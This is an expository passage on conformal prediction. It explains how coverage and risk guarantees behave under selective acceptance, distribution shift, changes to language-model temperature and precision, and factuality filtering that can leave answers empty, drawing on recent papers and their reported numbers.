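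A second method, InfoSCOP, uses part of the calibration data to remove unpromising cases before running InfoSP on the rest. InfoSP was too cautious when the task was to exclude birds, and this filtering let InfoSCOP report more useful sets. The filtering did not help when the task was to rule out any one animal, and splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the final calibration.

Producing more single-answer sets does not guarantee that those answers meet the target error rate. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a score designed to give many single-answer sets while keeping overall coverage on target. A hospital that files those answers automatically still needs to check their error rate separately.

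### Controlling the error rate among accepted cases

Recalibration keeps the selected cases and makes their prediction sets large enough for the coverage guarantee to hold. This suits a chemist who has already chosen 60 compounds and wants a plausible range for each one's activity. A hospital that acts on a single answer for each case may prefer to keep the answers unchanged and accept fewer of them, until the error rate among accepted cases is low enough. The certified abstention thresholds discussed earlier do this if the certified risk is the error rate among accepted cases rather than among all cases.

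*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) says that engineering models should also abstain when their intervals are too wide to inform a decision. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) applies abstention to text generation, where the risk is the chance that an answer is wrong given that the system did not reply "I don't know". *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two approaches, with one threshold for accepting a case and another for the size of its prediction set.

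For shortlists, Jin and Candès control the false discovery rate, the expected share of shortlisted candidates that are wrong picks. Each candidate gets a p-value, which is small when few inactive calibration compounds look as promising as the candidate does. For m candidates and a permitted rate q, the method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and shortlists the k candidates with the smallest p-values. With a p-value cut-off of t, at most about mt inactive compounds should be shortlisted, and the rule keeps their estimated share of the shortlist, mt/k, at or below q. In the HIV data, the actual rate almost matched the permitted one, and the method found far more active compounds than a Bonferroni correction did.

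A hospital that uses a model to screen out patients predicted to be low-risk can use the same method to limit the share of those patients who are actually high-risk.

Shorter shortlists require more calibration data. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration compounds. With 1,000 candidates and q = 0.20, a shortlist of 30 therefore requires at least 166 calibration compounds, and a shortlist of three requires at least 1,666. Bonferroni's correction requires at least 4,999 to select any candidate. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) cites a 2025 application of conformal selection to compound screening.

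The false discovery rate is still an average, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out. At a rate of 10%, nine out of ten shortlists could be perfect while the other contained only inactive compounds. The paper instead bounds the share of false picks in the shortlist actually obtained, which matters more to a company that can afford only one round of tests.

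A recent application to identity photographs shows why the developer has to choose the right guarantee. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) describes a system that checks photographs against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization and requires a retake when the prediction set does not give a single answer. With a separate threshold for each class, 90% of test photographs got a single answer, and coverage of photographs that broke the rules was at most 1.1 percentage points below target. But tuned abstention rules with similar retake rates had the same or a lower false positive rate among the decided photographs. The conformal thresholds controlled how often the prediction sets included a true violation, not the error rate among the photographs that the system decided.

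## Deployment data that differ from the calibration data

A guarantee calibrated at one hospital does not apply at a second hospital with a different scanner, older patients or another laboratory's stain, because the new patches are not exchangeable with the calibration patches. Zhou and Wang's certified thresholds failed for this reason when the calibration data left out whole groups.

A change in the mix of patients can be enough to lower coverage. The program described earlier has 95% coverage for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest. Suppose the harder group makes up 30% of patients at the second hospital and nothing else differs. Coverage there is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 80%. The miss rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, although the program performs exactly as before on each kind of patient.

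### How exchangeability fails

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of each answer for a given input stays the same. In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. A cancer centre, for example, sees more cancer-associated stroma than a screening clinic does. Some shifts fit neither description. If pathologists revise the definition of a tissue type, the same image can get a different label than before.

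Differences between deployment and calibration data can also build up over time. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) predicted electricity use in Australia. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch.

Dependence between cases can break the guarantee even when every case comes from the same population. Suppose a hospital calibrates on 1,000 patches, 200 from each of five patients, and all the patches from one patient have the same score. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, which belongs to the patient with the highest score. A patch from a sixth patient scores no higher than that with probability 5/6, so average coverage is only 83%. The calibration set effectively contains five examples, too few for any finite threshold to guarantee 90%. Real patches from one patient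 vary, so the loss would usually be smaller. Treating each patient as a single calibration example avoids the problem if there are enough patients.

The program's output can also change later data. A sepsis alert may lead to treatment that prevents the sepsis, so patients now have different outcomes from earlier patients with the same readings. Decisions also affect which cases get labels. In the earlier example, the pathologist saw only the 400 patches with larger sets. If the hospital later recalibrates on those patches, it will see a miss rate of 2.5% and make its sets smaller, although the true rate was already 10%.

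Feedback is easier to correct for when the user controls it. A chemist who uses a model to choose which compounds to test next knows the selection rule, and can use it to work out how the new compounds differ from the old ones.

### Two tests on language models

Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, studied the step-by-step solutions that language models write, which often begin correctly and then go wrong. Their method scores each step for its risk of error and keeps the steps before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. Conformal risk control sets the threshold to keep the probability that the kept steps contain an error, according to the dataset's labels, at or below 5%. The method allows steps within a solution to depend on each other because it treats the whole solution as one example.

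When the calibration and test solutions came from the same dataset, the measured risk was between 4.3% and 5.1% on all six datasets. Cheung and colleagues then fitted the scores and calibrated the threshold on arithmetic expressions, and applied both to GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The risk rose to 14.8%, almost three times the limit. With the datasets swapped, it was 5.1%.

The risk on arithmetic was only 5.1% mainly because arithmetic solutions seldom contain errors. About 8.3% do, so the risk would have been 8.3% even if the system had kept every step. In both directions of transfer, the solutions that the system kept whole contained errors about as often as solutions in general, at roughly 21% for word problems and 8% for arithmetic. The system was therefore hardly better than chance at recognising a sound solution in the other subject.

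Even within one subject, a change in difficulty could push the risk above the 5% limit. With a threshold calibrated on arithmetic as a whole, the risk was about 2% at the two lowest of four difficulty levels and 7.3% at the highest, which is the risk a user who asked only the hardest questions would face.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested many more shifts in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They gave 16 open models about 10,000 six-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For each model, they calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, which gives 272 ordered pairs, with a target coverage of 90%. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the target, and several models were below 90% in more than half of their pairs.

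Chance alone would put nearly half the pairs below 90%. But with about 590 questions per subject, chance would usually move the measured coverage by no more than three or four percentage points, so the pairs well below 90% are stronger evidence than those just below it that the shift between subjects reduced coverage.

### Weighting by the ratio of the two populations

If the inputs have changed but their relation to the answers has not, a developer can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble deployment. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each case by w(x), the ratio of input x's frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration. In the two-hospital example, the harder group goes from 10% to 30% of patients, so its cases get a weight of 3. The other patients go from 90% to 70%, so their cases get a weight of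 about 0.78.

For a new input x, calibration case i then counts for a share

w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

and the threshold is the smallest score at which these shares add up to at least 1−α. The remaining share belongs to the new case, whose score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. If all the weights equal 1, this is the ordinary n+1 rule. With the right weights, the guarantee of at least 90% average coverage holds again.

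Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they calibrated on a quarter of the data and resampled the test cases to favour certain values of two inputs. Ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without this shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. They used the true weights, which they knew because they had created the shift.

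Coverage also varied more from trial to trial, because uneven weights make the calibration set effectively smaller. Its effective size is commonly approximated as (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is about 690 for the 1,000 calibration cases in the two-hospital example. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of patient who never appears in the calibration set, because the required weight would be infinite and there are no cases to apply it to.

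Outside experiments, the developer has to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives an input a 75% chance of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. This method needs no deployment labels, but it works poorly for inputs as complex as text. Lin and colleagues consider direct estimation from prompts infeasible. A new prompt can also get such a large weight that its share of the total weight exceeds α, and the prediction set must then include every possible answer.

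The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues uses the same approach for label shift, again taking the weights from the ratio of the two populations. Both versions assume that some part of the relation between inputs and answers stays fixed. Unlabelled inputs can reveal a change in the mix of patients, but not whether patients with the same readings still have the same diagnoses.

### Giving less weight to distant cases

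Barber and colleagues drop the assumption about what stays fixed. The developer chooses weights between 0 and 1 in advance, for example giving less weight to older cases, and the guarantee becomes

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ).

Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The distance d is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The factor w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution of the sequence, and the full 1−α guarantee holds for any fixed weights the developer chose.

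Suppose the cases are independent and the population drifts by a distance of 0.0001 from each case to the next. Because the cases are independent, the distance after a swap is at most twice the distance between the two populations involved. For 1,000 equally weighted calibration cases and a 90% target, the bound subtracts 10 percentage points and guarantees 80% coverage. If each case instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the bound subtracts about two points and guarantees about 88%, but the weighting reduces the effective calibration size to about 200.

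Nobody knows the 0.0001, because measuring it would take labelled cases from the deployment population, and a steadily drifting population may supply only one case before it changes again. Barber and colleagues point out that a rough idea of the drift is enough to choose sensible weights. Those weights may well improve coverage, as they did for electricity use, but the developer still can't promise a particular percentage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on the same bound, so its guarantee also depends on distances that the user usually cannot measure.

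Lin and colleagues combine the two kinds of weighting for text. They convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and estimate the ratio from those. They also replace the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one unusual question can't make the system return every answer. Median coverage rose for all 16 models, and coverage fell far below 90% for fewer pairs of subjects, but the answer sets were moderately larger. The method needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject, and the coverage it guarantees is still the target minus a weighted sum of unknown distances.

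### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

Where the true answer arrives soon after each prediction, the system can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working value that changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The value of errₜ is 1 if the set for case t misses the truth and 0 otherwise. The experiments use a step size γ of 0.005. With a target of α = 0.10, each miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and each hit raises it by 0.0005.

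The guarantee follows from the update rule and makes no assumption about the data. If the working value falls below 0, the system returns every possible answer and cannot miss, so the value rises again. If it goes above 1, the system returns the empty set and must miss, so the value falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1+γ, which is possible only if misses make up close to a fraction α of cases in the long run. After T cases, the miss rate differs from α by at most

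(max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a starting value of α₁ = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, so the miss rate could be 18 percentage points too high after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points too high after 10,000.

Even when the average miss rate is exactly on target, the misses can all occur in one period. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a week and the sets contain the truth for all 900 patients in the first nine weeks. The working value climbs from 0.10 to 0.55, so the sets shrink. In the tenth week a different kind of patient arrives and all 100 sets miss, which brings the value back to exactly 0.10. The clinic has had 100 misses in 1,000 decisions, which is the promised rate of 10%, but all of them were in the tenth week.

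With a larger step size, the method reacts faster but the sets are less stable. With γ = 0.05, the bound after 1,000 cases shrinks to 1.9 points. But three misses in a row would push a working value of 0.10 below 0, and the next set would include every possible answer.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show four for which a fixed α clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over each 500-day window stayed within the range that chance would produce for all 12 stocks. But that window is too long to reveal a short failure. Ten misses in a row would lower coverage by about two percentage points, not much more than its ordinary random variation.

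Later work addresses part of this problem. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods and doesn't require the user to know the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) rebuilds the prediction sets to respond sooner to a change, but it still guarantees only average coverage over the long run.

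All these methods need timely labels. If the clinic learns the correct labels only for patients its doctors review, the working value depends on the miss rate among those patients, which may be much lower than the rate among everyone else.

### Preparing for a named class of shifts

A developer with no deployment labels can instead calibrate for the worst shift in some class. Gibbs and Candès describe a method by Maxime Cauchois and colleagues that uses a smaller α from the start to guarantee coverage whenever the deployment population is within a chosen distance ρ of the calibration population.

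If the calibration and deployment populations are at most 0.05 apart in total variation distance, no event can differ in probability by more than five percentage points, so a 95% coverage target in calibration ensures at least 90% coverage in deployment. If they may be 0.10 apart, ensuring 90% coverage requires a calibration target of 100%, and in general the prediction sets must then include every possible answer.

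The developer has to choose both the distance measure and its limit. Gibbs and Candès note that this setting provides no data for estimating the size of the shift. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the developer's judgement about future patients.

### Coverage within each class needs deployment labels

Unlabelled cases from a new hospital are cheap to collect, but no number of them can, in general, restore coverage for every tissue type without making the sets larger than they need to be. Han and Qu (2026) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Class Conditional Coverage under Distribution Shift* for shifts that may affect inputs and labels together, when the developer has labels only from the old population.

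Suppose 30% of the new hospital's images have an unfamiliar tint. In one scenario, none of the tinted images show cancer-associated stroma. In another, half of all stroma images are tinted, and nothing else about a tinted image indicates whether it shows stroma. The unlabelled images look the same in both scenarios, so a program without new labels must return the same sets in both. To cover 90% of stroma images in the second scenario, it has to list stroma for at least 80% of the tinted ones. It then lists stroma just as often for tinted images in the first scenario, where stroma is never correct, which adds at least 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 useless answers to the average set.

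The program can still reach 90% in every class by returning large enough sets. The developer can also avoid the problem if there is good reason to assume a simpler shift, such as label shift. Each tissue type then looks the same as before, so the old hospital's separate threshold for each type remains valid.

Otherwise the developer needs labels from the new hospital. The minimum is nine per class, but thresholds based on so few labels are unstable. The number of labels per class must grow in proportion to log(K)/ε² to bring the thresholds for all K classes within a tolerance ε of their ideal values, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. Han and Qu prove that, with a fixed number of labels per class, no procedure can improve on this rate, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

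They tested recalibration on NTU-60, a collection of recordings of people performing 60 actions, with different people in the calibration and deployment data. Recalibrating each class on 19 new labels gave average coverage of 76% in the weakest tenth of classes, compared with 79% under the old thresholds. The new thresholds did better only from about 42 labels per class, or 2,520 in total. A stricter version guarantees coverage for all 60 classes at once with 95% confidence. It needed 74 labels per class to make every threshold finite, and with 149 per class its prediction sets were still 2.25 times as large as those from ordinary recalibration.

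Rare classes further increase the number of labels needed, because a developer who labels cases as they arrive collects few examples of them. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed 91 labels for a finite threshold. A total of 31,395 labels would have been enough if spread evenly, but when class frequencies differed by up to a factor of ten, that many labels left an average of 59% of the thresholds infinite.

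### Shifts that cost little

Many shifts reduce coverage far less than the worst case allows. The bound by Barber and colleagues also applies to ordinary conformal prediction, where every weight is 1, and it shows that a small departure from exchangeability can cause only a small loss of coverage. The distances in the bound can be measured between scores instead of between full data sets. If a new scanner changes the background colour of an image but not the model's errors, coverage may not fall at all. A shift can also raise coverage, for example when the new cases are easier to predict.

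Han and Qu's experiments include several mild shifts. In the table, "one threshold" is ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target, and "per class" calibrates a separate threshold for each class on the old data.

| Change from calibration to deployment | Classes | Average coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, per class | Set size, one threshold | Set size, per class |
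|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions: new people | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.85 | 4.74 |
| Actions: new camera angle | 60 | 92.4% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 4.17 | 5.21 |
| Actions: new dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Small photographs: image corruption | 100 | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Household objects: clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.56 | 3.31 |
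| Varied objects: sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.88 | 13.93 |

Average coverage fell by about two points with new people and did not fall with a new camera angle. It rose well above the target in both moves to photographs, probably because photographs are easier for the classifier than drawings. A laboratory manager who cares only about the total number of errors could reasonably have kept the old threshold in these four cases.

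With the new sensor, however, coverage fell to about 50%. The sets contained 0.72 answers on average, so at least 28% of them were empty.

The averages also hide weak classes, as they did without a shift. The move from clip art to photographs had the highest average coverage in the table, yet one class had only 19%. Separate thresholds from the old data raised that to 86% but doubled the size of the sets. For sketches, they raised coverage for the worst class but lowered average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 87% to 78% and nearly tripled the size of the sets. Han and Qu found nothing in the old thresholds alone that a developer could have used to predict which of these outcomes would occur.

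## A changed system facing unchanged inputs

A guarantee can also fail when the cases stay the same and the system changes. The scores depend on everything between the input and the final probabilities, including the model version, its numerical precision, the prompt and any other text the model sees. If a hospital calibrates its tissue classifier and then installs a compressed copy to run on cheaper hardware, the new scores may not be exchangeable with the old ones, even for the same patches.

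The way a language model runs routinely changes while its inputs stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) point out in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* that operators compress models to save memory, and that system defaults or users' choices can change the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. Evaluations of conformal prediction for language models usually calibrate and test in the same setting, so they cannot reveal failures caused by these changes.

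### How a changed score moves coverage

Suppose the threshold is set so that about 90% of true answers score at or below it during calibration. Coverage in deployment is the share of true answers that score at or below that same threshold after the system changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) shows that the loss of coverage equals the share of cases whose true answer moves above the threshold, minus the share whose true answer moves below it. A change can therefore alter every score with little loss of coverage, provided that few true answers cross the threshold.

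A model divides its raw outputs by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. If each answer is a single token, meaning a word or part of a word, this is the same as raising each answer's probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, their squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A rule that keeps answers with a probability of at least 0.30 returns the first two answers at temperature 1 but only the first at temperature 0.5. If the second answer is correct, the set now misses it, even though the question, the model and the ranking of the answers are the same.

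Raising the temperature can also remove the correct answer from the set. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 at temperature 1, so the first has a probability of about 0.99 at temperature 0.5. A rule calibrated at temperature 0.5 might include only answers with a probability of at least 0.95. No answer reaches that threshold at temperature 1, so the set is empty. Raising the temperature tends to remove the correct answer on easy questions, where calibration has produced a very high threshold, while lowering it tends to do so on hard questions, where the correct answer is often not the model's first choice.

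### Eight language models in twelve settings

Doula and Mühlhäuser measured these effects on eight small open models, with up to about seven billion parameters, using four tasks with fixed lists of possible answers. CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five options, DBPedia-14 involves choosing a text's topic from a list of 14, MMLU-Pro has hard exam questions with about 9.5 options on average, and MobileActions involves choosing which function a phone should run. They tested 12 settings, combining three levels of precision (16, 8 or 4 bits per number) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). Each answer's score was one minus its probability, and the coverage target was 90%.

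In the first experiment, every model was deployed at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5, and only the calibration setting varied. The table shows coverage averaged over the eight models, and the last column uses each model's worst calibration setting.

| Task | Calibrated in the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
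| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The MMLU-Pro results probably arise because the questions are hard for these models. With matched calibration, the average set contains 7.1 of the 9.5 options, so the threshold has to admit low-probability answers. A low temperature pushes those probabilities towards zero. Unlucky calibration sets cannot explain the results, because matched calibration gave every model coverage between 89.9% and 90.6%.

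A user would have trouble noticing this failure. With the worst calibration setting, the average prediction set on MMLU-Pro shrank from 7.1 options to 2.6. Smaller sets usually suggest a more certain model, but here coverage fell from 90% to 51%.

A stricter target of 95% offered little protection, as average coverage under mismatched calibration on MMLU-Pro was still only 69%. The choice of score mattered more. One alternative adds up the probabilities of the answers from the most likely down to the candidate, and its coverage fell from 97% to 73%. Another adds a penalty that grows with the candidate's rank, and its coverage fell only from 96% to 88%. The penalty probably helps because temperature does not change the ranking of single-token answers. For such answers, temperature would not affect a score based on rank alone, but that score would return the same number of answers for every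 question and so would not show which questions are hard.

### Temperature matters more than precision

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either temperature or precision is enough to cause a mismatch. Their averages do not quite establish this, because each of their two further experiments fixed one factor in deployment but still varied both in calibration.

The averages suggest that temperature has a larger effect than precision. With deployment at temperature 0.5, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro averaged 64.8% across all three levels of precision, almost the same as the 63.9% for 4-bit precision alone. With deployment at 4-bit precision, it averaged 84.2% across all four temperatures. That average includes the 63.9% at temperature 0.5, so coverage at the three higher temperatures must have averaged about 91%.

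Results for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on DBPedia-14 come closer to isolating the effect of precision. For both models, the largest of the 12 thresholds evidently came from 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5, since using it in that setting gave almost exactly the same coverage and set size as matched calibration. The reported averages imply that this threshold gave about 94% coverage at the same temperature with 8-bit or 16-bit precision. Changing only the precision therefore raised coverage by about four percentage points in these cases.

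### When a mismatch raises coverage

Some mismatches between calibration and deployment settings produce more coverage than the user asked for. Qwen2.5-7B, deployed at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5, averaged 94.6% coverage on DBPedia-14 and 93.9% on MobileActions when calibrated under different settings. The lowest coverage from any of those calibration settings on MobileActions was 91.1%. A developer who tested only this deployment setting might conclude that the model tolerates mismatches well.

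The same model failed badly on DBPedia-14 at other temperatures. Its mismatched coverage averaged 56.7% over all four deployment temperatures, and 22.0% with the worst calibration setting for each temperature. That worst-case coverage was 88.1% at temperature 0.5, so it must have been close to zero at the other three. The sets contained 0.22 answers on average, so nearly all were empty at those three temperatures. This looks like the second worked example on a large scale, with a rule calibrated on near-certain answers applied to flatter probabilities.

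So the direction of the error depends on the task, the model and both settings. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicts it and offer no theory of which changes will do harm.

### Prompts, context and model versions

A new prompt can also void a guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions or abstain, with a 10% limit on errors among the questions they answer. They report that recalibration can restore their method's guarantees after the prompt changes. The method remained robust when they reduced the models' numerical precision, which fits the modest effect of precision described above.

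Coverage also depends on the rest of the context. Hu and Su found that coverage calibrated on models answering alone fell from 90% to 74% when the models saw others agree on a wrong answer.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) describe a system that limits the share of legitimate emails that a phishing filter flags. The guarantee assumes a fixed scoring model, so after any update they advise the developer to freeze the new model, collect fresh legitimate emails, score them and recompute the threshold, in that order, before deployment.

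One of their experiments shows why a developer might accept that work. They compared a filter that used a single randomised score from GPT-4o with one that averaged three, and calibrated each separately for a 1% limit on false alarms. Both flagged about 0.5% of legitimate emails, but averaging raised the share of phishing and spam emails caught from 28.5% to 73.2%.

### Three repairs and their cost

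The most direct repair is to calibrate separately in every setting the system will use. This is easier than recalibrating for a new hospital, because the questions and their correct answers have not changed. The developer can run the new system on the old labelled examples, and needs new ones only if the new model may have been trained on them. Temperature is especially easy to handle, since one set of raw outputs gives the probabilities at every temperature. A developer with access to those outputs can also compute the scores at the calibration temperature, whatever temperature the system uses to write its replies.

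Separate calibration works only if the system can identify which setting produced each output. Otherwise, the developer can compute a threshold for each setting and always use the largest. Raising a threshold can only add answers to a set, so average coverage is at least 90% in every calibrated setting. The guarantee does not extend to other settings, such as a temperature of 0.3 if the developer did not calibrate for it.

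The third repair tries to infer the setting from the output:

1. Use half of the calibration data to compute a threshold for each setting, with a target of 95%.
2. For a new output, count how many answers each of the 12 thresholds would keep.
3. Give these 12 counts to a classifier, which returns a list of plausible settings. The other half of the data calibrates this list to contain the true setting 95% of the time.
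4. Apply the largest threshold among the plausible settings.

The two 5% error rates give a combined error rate of at most 10%, so average coverage is at least 90%. This guarantee is weaker than the one from using the largest threshold, because it averages over settings and holds only if the mix of settings in deployment matches the mix in the calibration data.

The next table gives the average number of answers per set for the eight models at 4-bit precision, averaged over the four deployment temperatures.

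| Task | Separate calibration | Largest threshold | Inferred setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| DBPedia-14 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| MobileActions | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, not knowing the setting nearly doubles the size of the sets, to almost four of the five options. On MMLU-Pro, both repairs return nearly every option. Both also exceed the coverage target, averaging 93% to 98% with the largest threshold and 96% to 99% with the inferred setting. Inferring the setting gives smaller sets than using the largest threshold on two of the tasks. On the other two, the stricter 95% target in its first step adds more options than the inference removes.

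The number of extra answers also depends on the temperature. At temperature 0.5, the largest threshold produced MMLU-Pro sets of 7.5 options, barely more than the 7.1 from separate calibration, because that temperature already requires one of the largest thresholds. Most of the extra answers appear at higher temperatures, where a much lower threshold would have been enough.

Calibrating once on a mixture of all 12 settings takes less work, but it guarantees coverage only on average over that mixture. On MMLU-Pro at 4-bit precision, coverage averaged 90% across the four temperatures, but it was 69% at temperature 0.5 and about 97% at the other three. A user who always ran the model at 0.5 would have had about three times the target error rate.

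## What the loss counts and what harm it leaves out

A developer can satisfy the first four premises and still control the wrong quantity, because the chosen loss is only a stand-in for the harm that users care about. If useless outputs have zero loss, or if the loss ignores some kinds of harm, the guarantee can hold exactly while the system serves its users badly. For example, the usual loss for written answers from language models counts only false statements.

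### How claim filtering works

A written answer may contain a dozen claims, some true and some false. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced a method that deletes the doubtful ones:

1. A language model splits each answer into short claims that a person could check separately.
2. A rating method gives each claim a number, which is higher when the claim looks more reliable. One such method counts how often the claim reappears when the model answers the question five more times.
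3. For each calibration question, a judge labels the claims true or false, and the program finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false one.
4. With n calibration questions, the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these cut-offs becomes the threshold.
5. For a new question, the program deletes every claim rated below the threshold, and a language model joins the rest into an answer.

The loss is 1 if any false claim remains in the filtered answer and 0 otherwise. By the usual ranking argument, the filtered answer contains no false claim with probability at least 1−α.

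An answer with no claims left has a loss of 0. The proof relies on this because some threshold has to be safe even for an answer in which every claim is false, and the only safe option then is to delete them all. An empty answer is therefore always safe, like a prediction set that lists all nine tissue types. A pathologist can see that a set of all nine types is useless, but a factuality figure that counts empty answers as correct doesn't reveal that any answers were empty.

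Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the threshold may leave answers uninformative or empty, though their own results were much better. They tested GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims.

### Empty answers that count as factual

Suppose the filter leaves 50 of 100 answers empty, and 40 of the other 50 contain only true claims. Empty answers count as factual, so measured factuality is (50 + 40)/100 = 90%, which meets a 90% target. But ten of the 50 answers with content contain errors, so factuality among those answers is only 80%. If the guarantee allows an overall error rate of α and a fraction p of answers have content, the error rate among those answers can be as high as α/p, the same limit as for other cases selected by a system's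 output.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in systems that searched Wikipedia up to three times before answering. With GPT-4o-mini and a 95% target, 96.4% of answers to Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, counted as fully supported, but only 9.7% had any content. Rehman and Yeh's later paper, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), tested the newer GPT-6 Luna and let the model decide when to search again. The table gives both papers' results at the 95% target.

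| Model | Questions | Answers with content | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

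The 71.7% is an average over 100 random splits of the data. The other reported figures imply that only about 63% of the answers with content were fully supported when all the splits are pooled. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of answers with content from 65% to 10%, but the fully supported share of those answers rose only from 70% to 72%.

GPT-6 Luna did better, but the filter must still have completely deleted fully supported answers to at least 48% of the questions in Natural Questions. Before filtering, 65.3% of the model's answers were fully supported, and afterwards only 17.2% had any content.

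Each of these experiments used only 60 questions, half of them for calibration. At a 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 calibration cut-offs, so one false claim with a high rating can leave most answers with no claims. A larger calibration set would make the threshold less erratic, but it would not help the rating method tell true claims from false ones.

### Measuring whether the answer is still useful

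Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, designed measures that expose this problem. They gave every model a reference text that they assumed was enough to answer the question, so an empty answer was always a failure. Besides ordinary factuality and the share of true claims kept, they report:

- The non-empty rate, which is the share of answers with at least one claim left.
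- Factuality among non-empty answers.
- Sufficiency, which is the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question.
- Conditional sufficiency, which divides the number of sufficient answers after filtering by the number before it.

Sufficiency measures whether a reply answers the question, which the non-empty rate doesn't detect. For example, "It is best to consult a healthcare provider" is a true, non-empty reply to a question about vaccine doses, but it is not sufficient.

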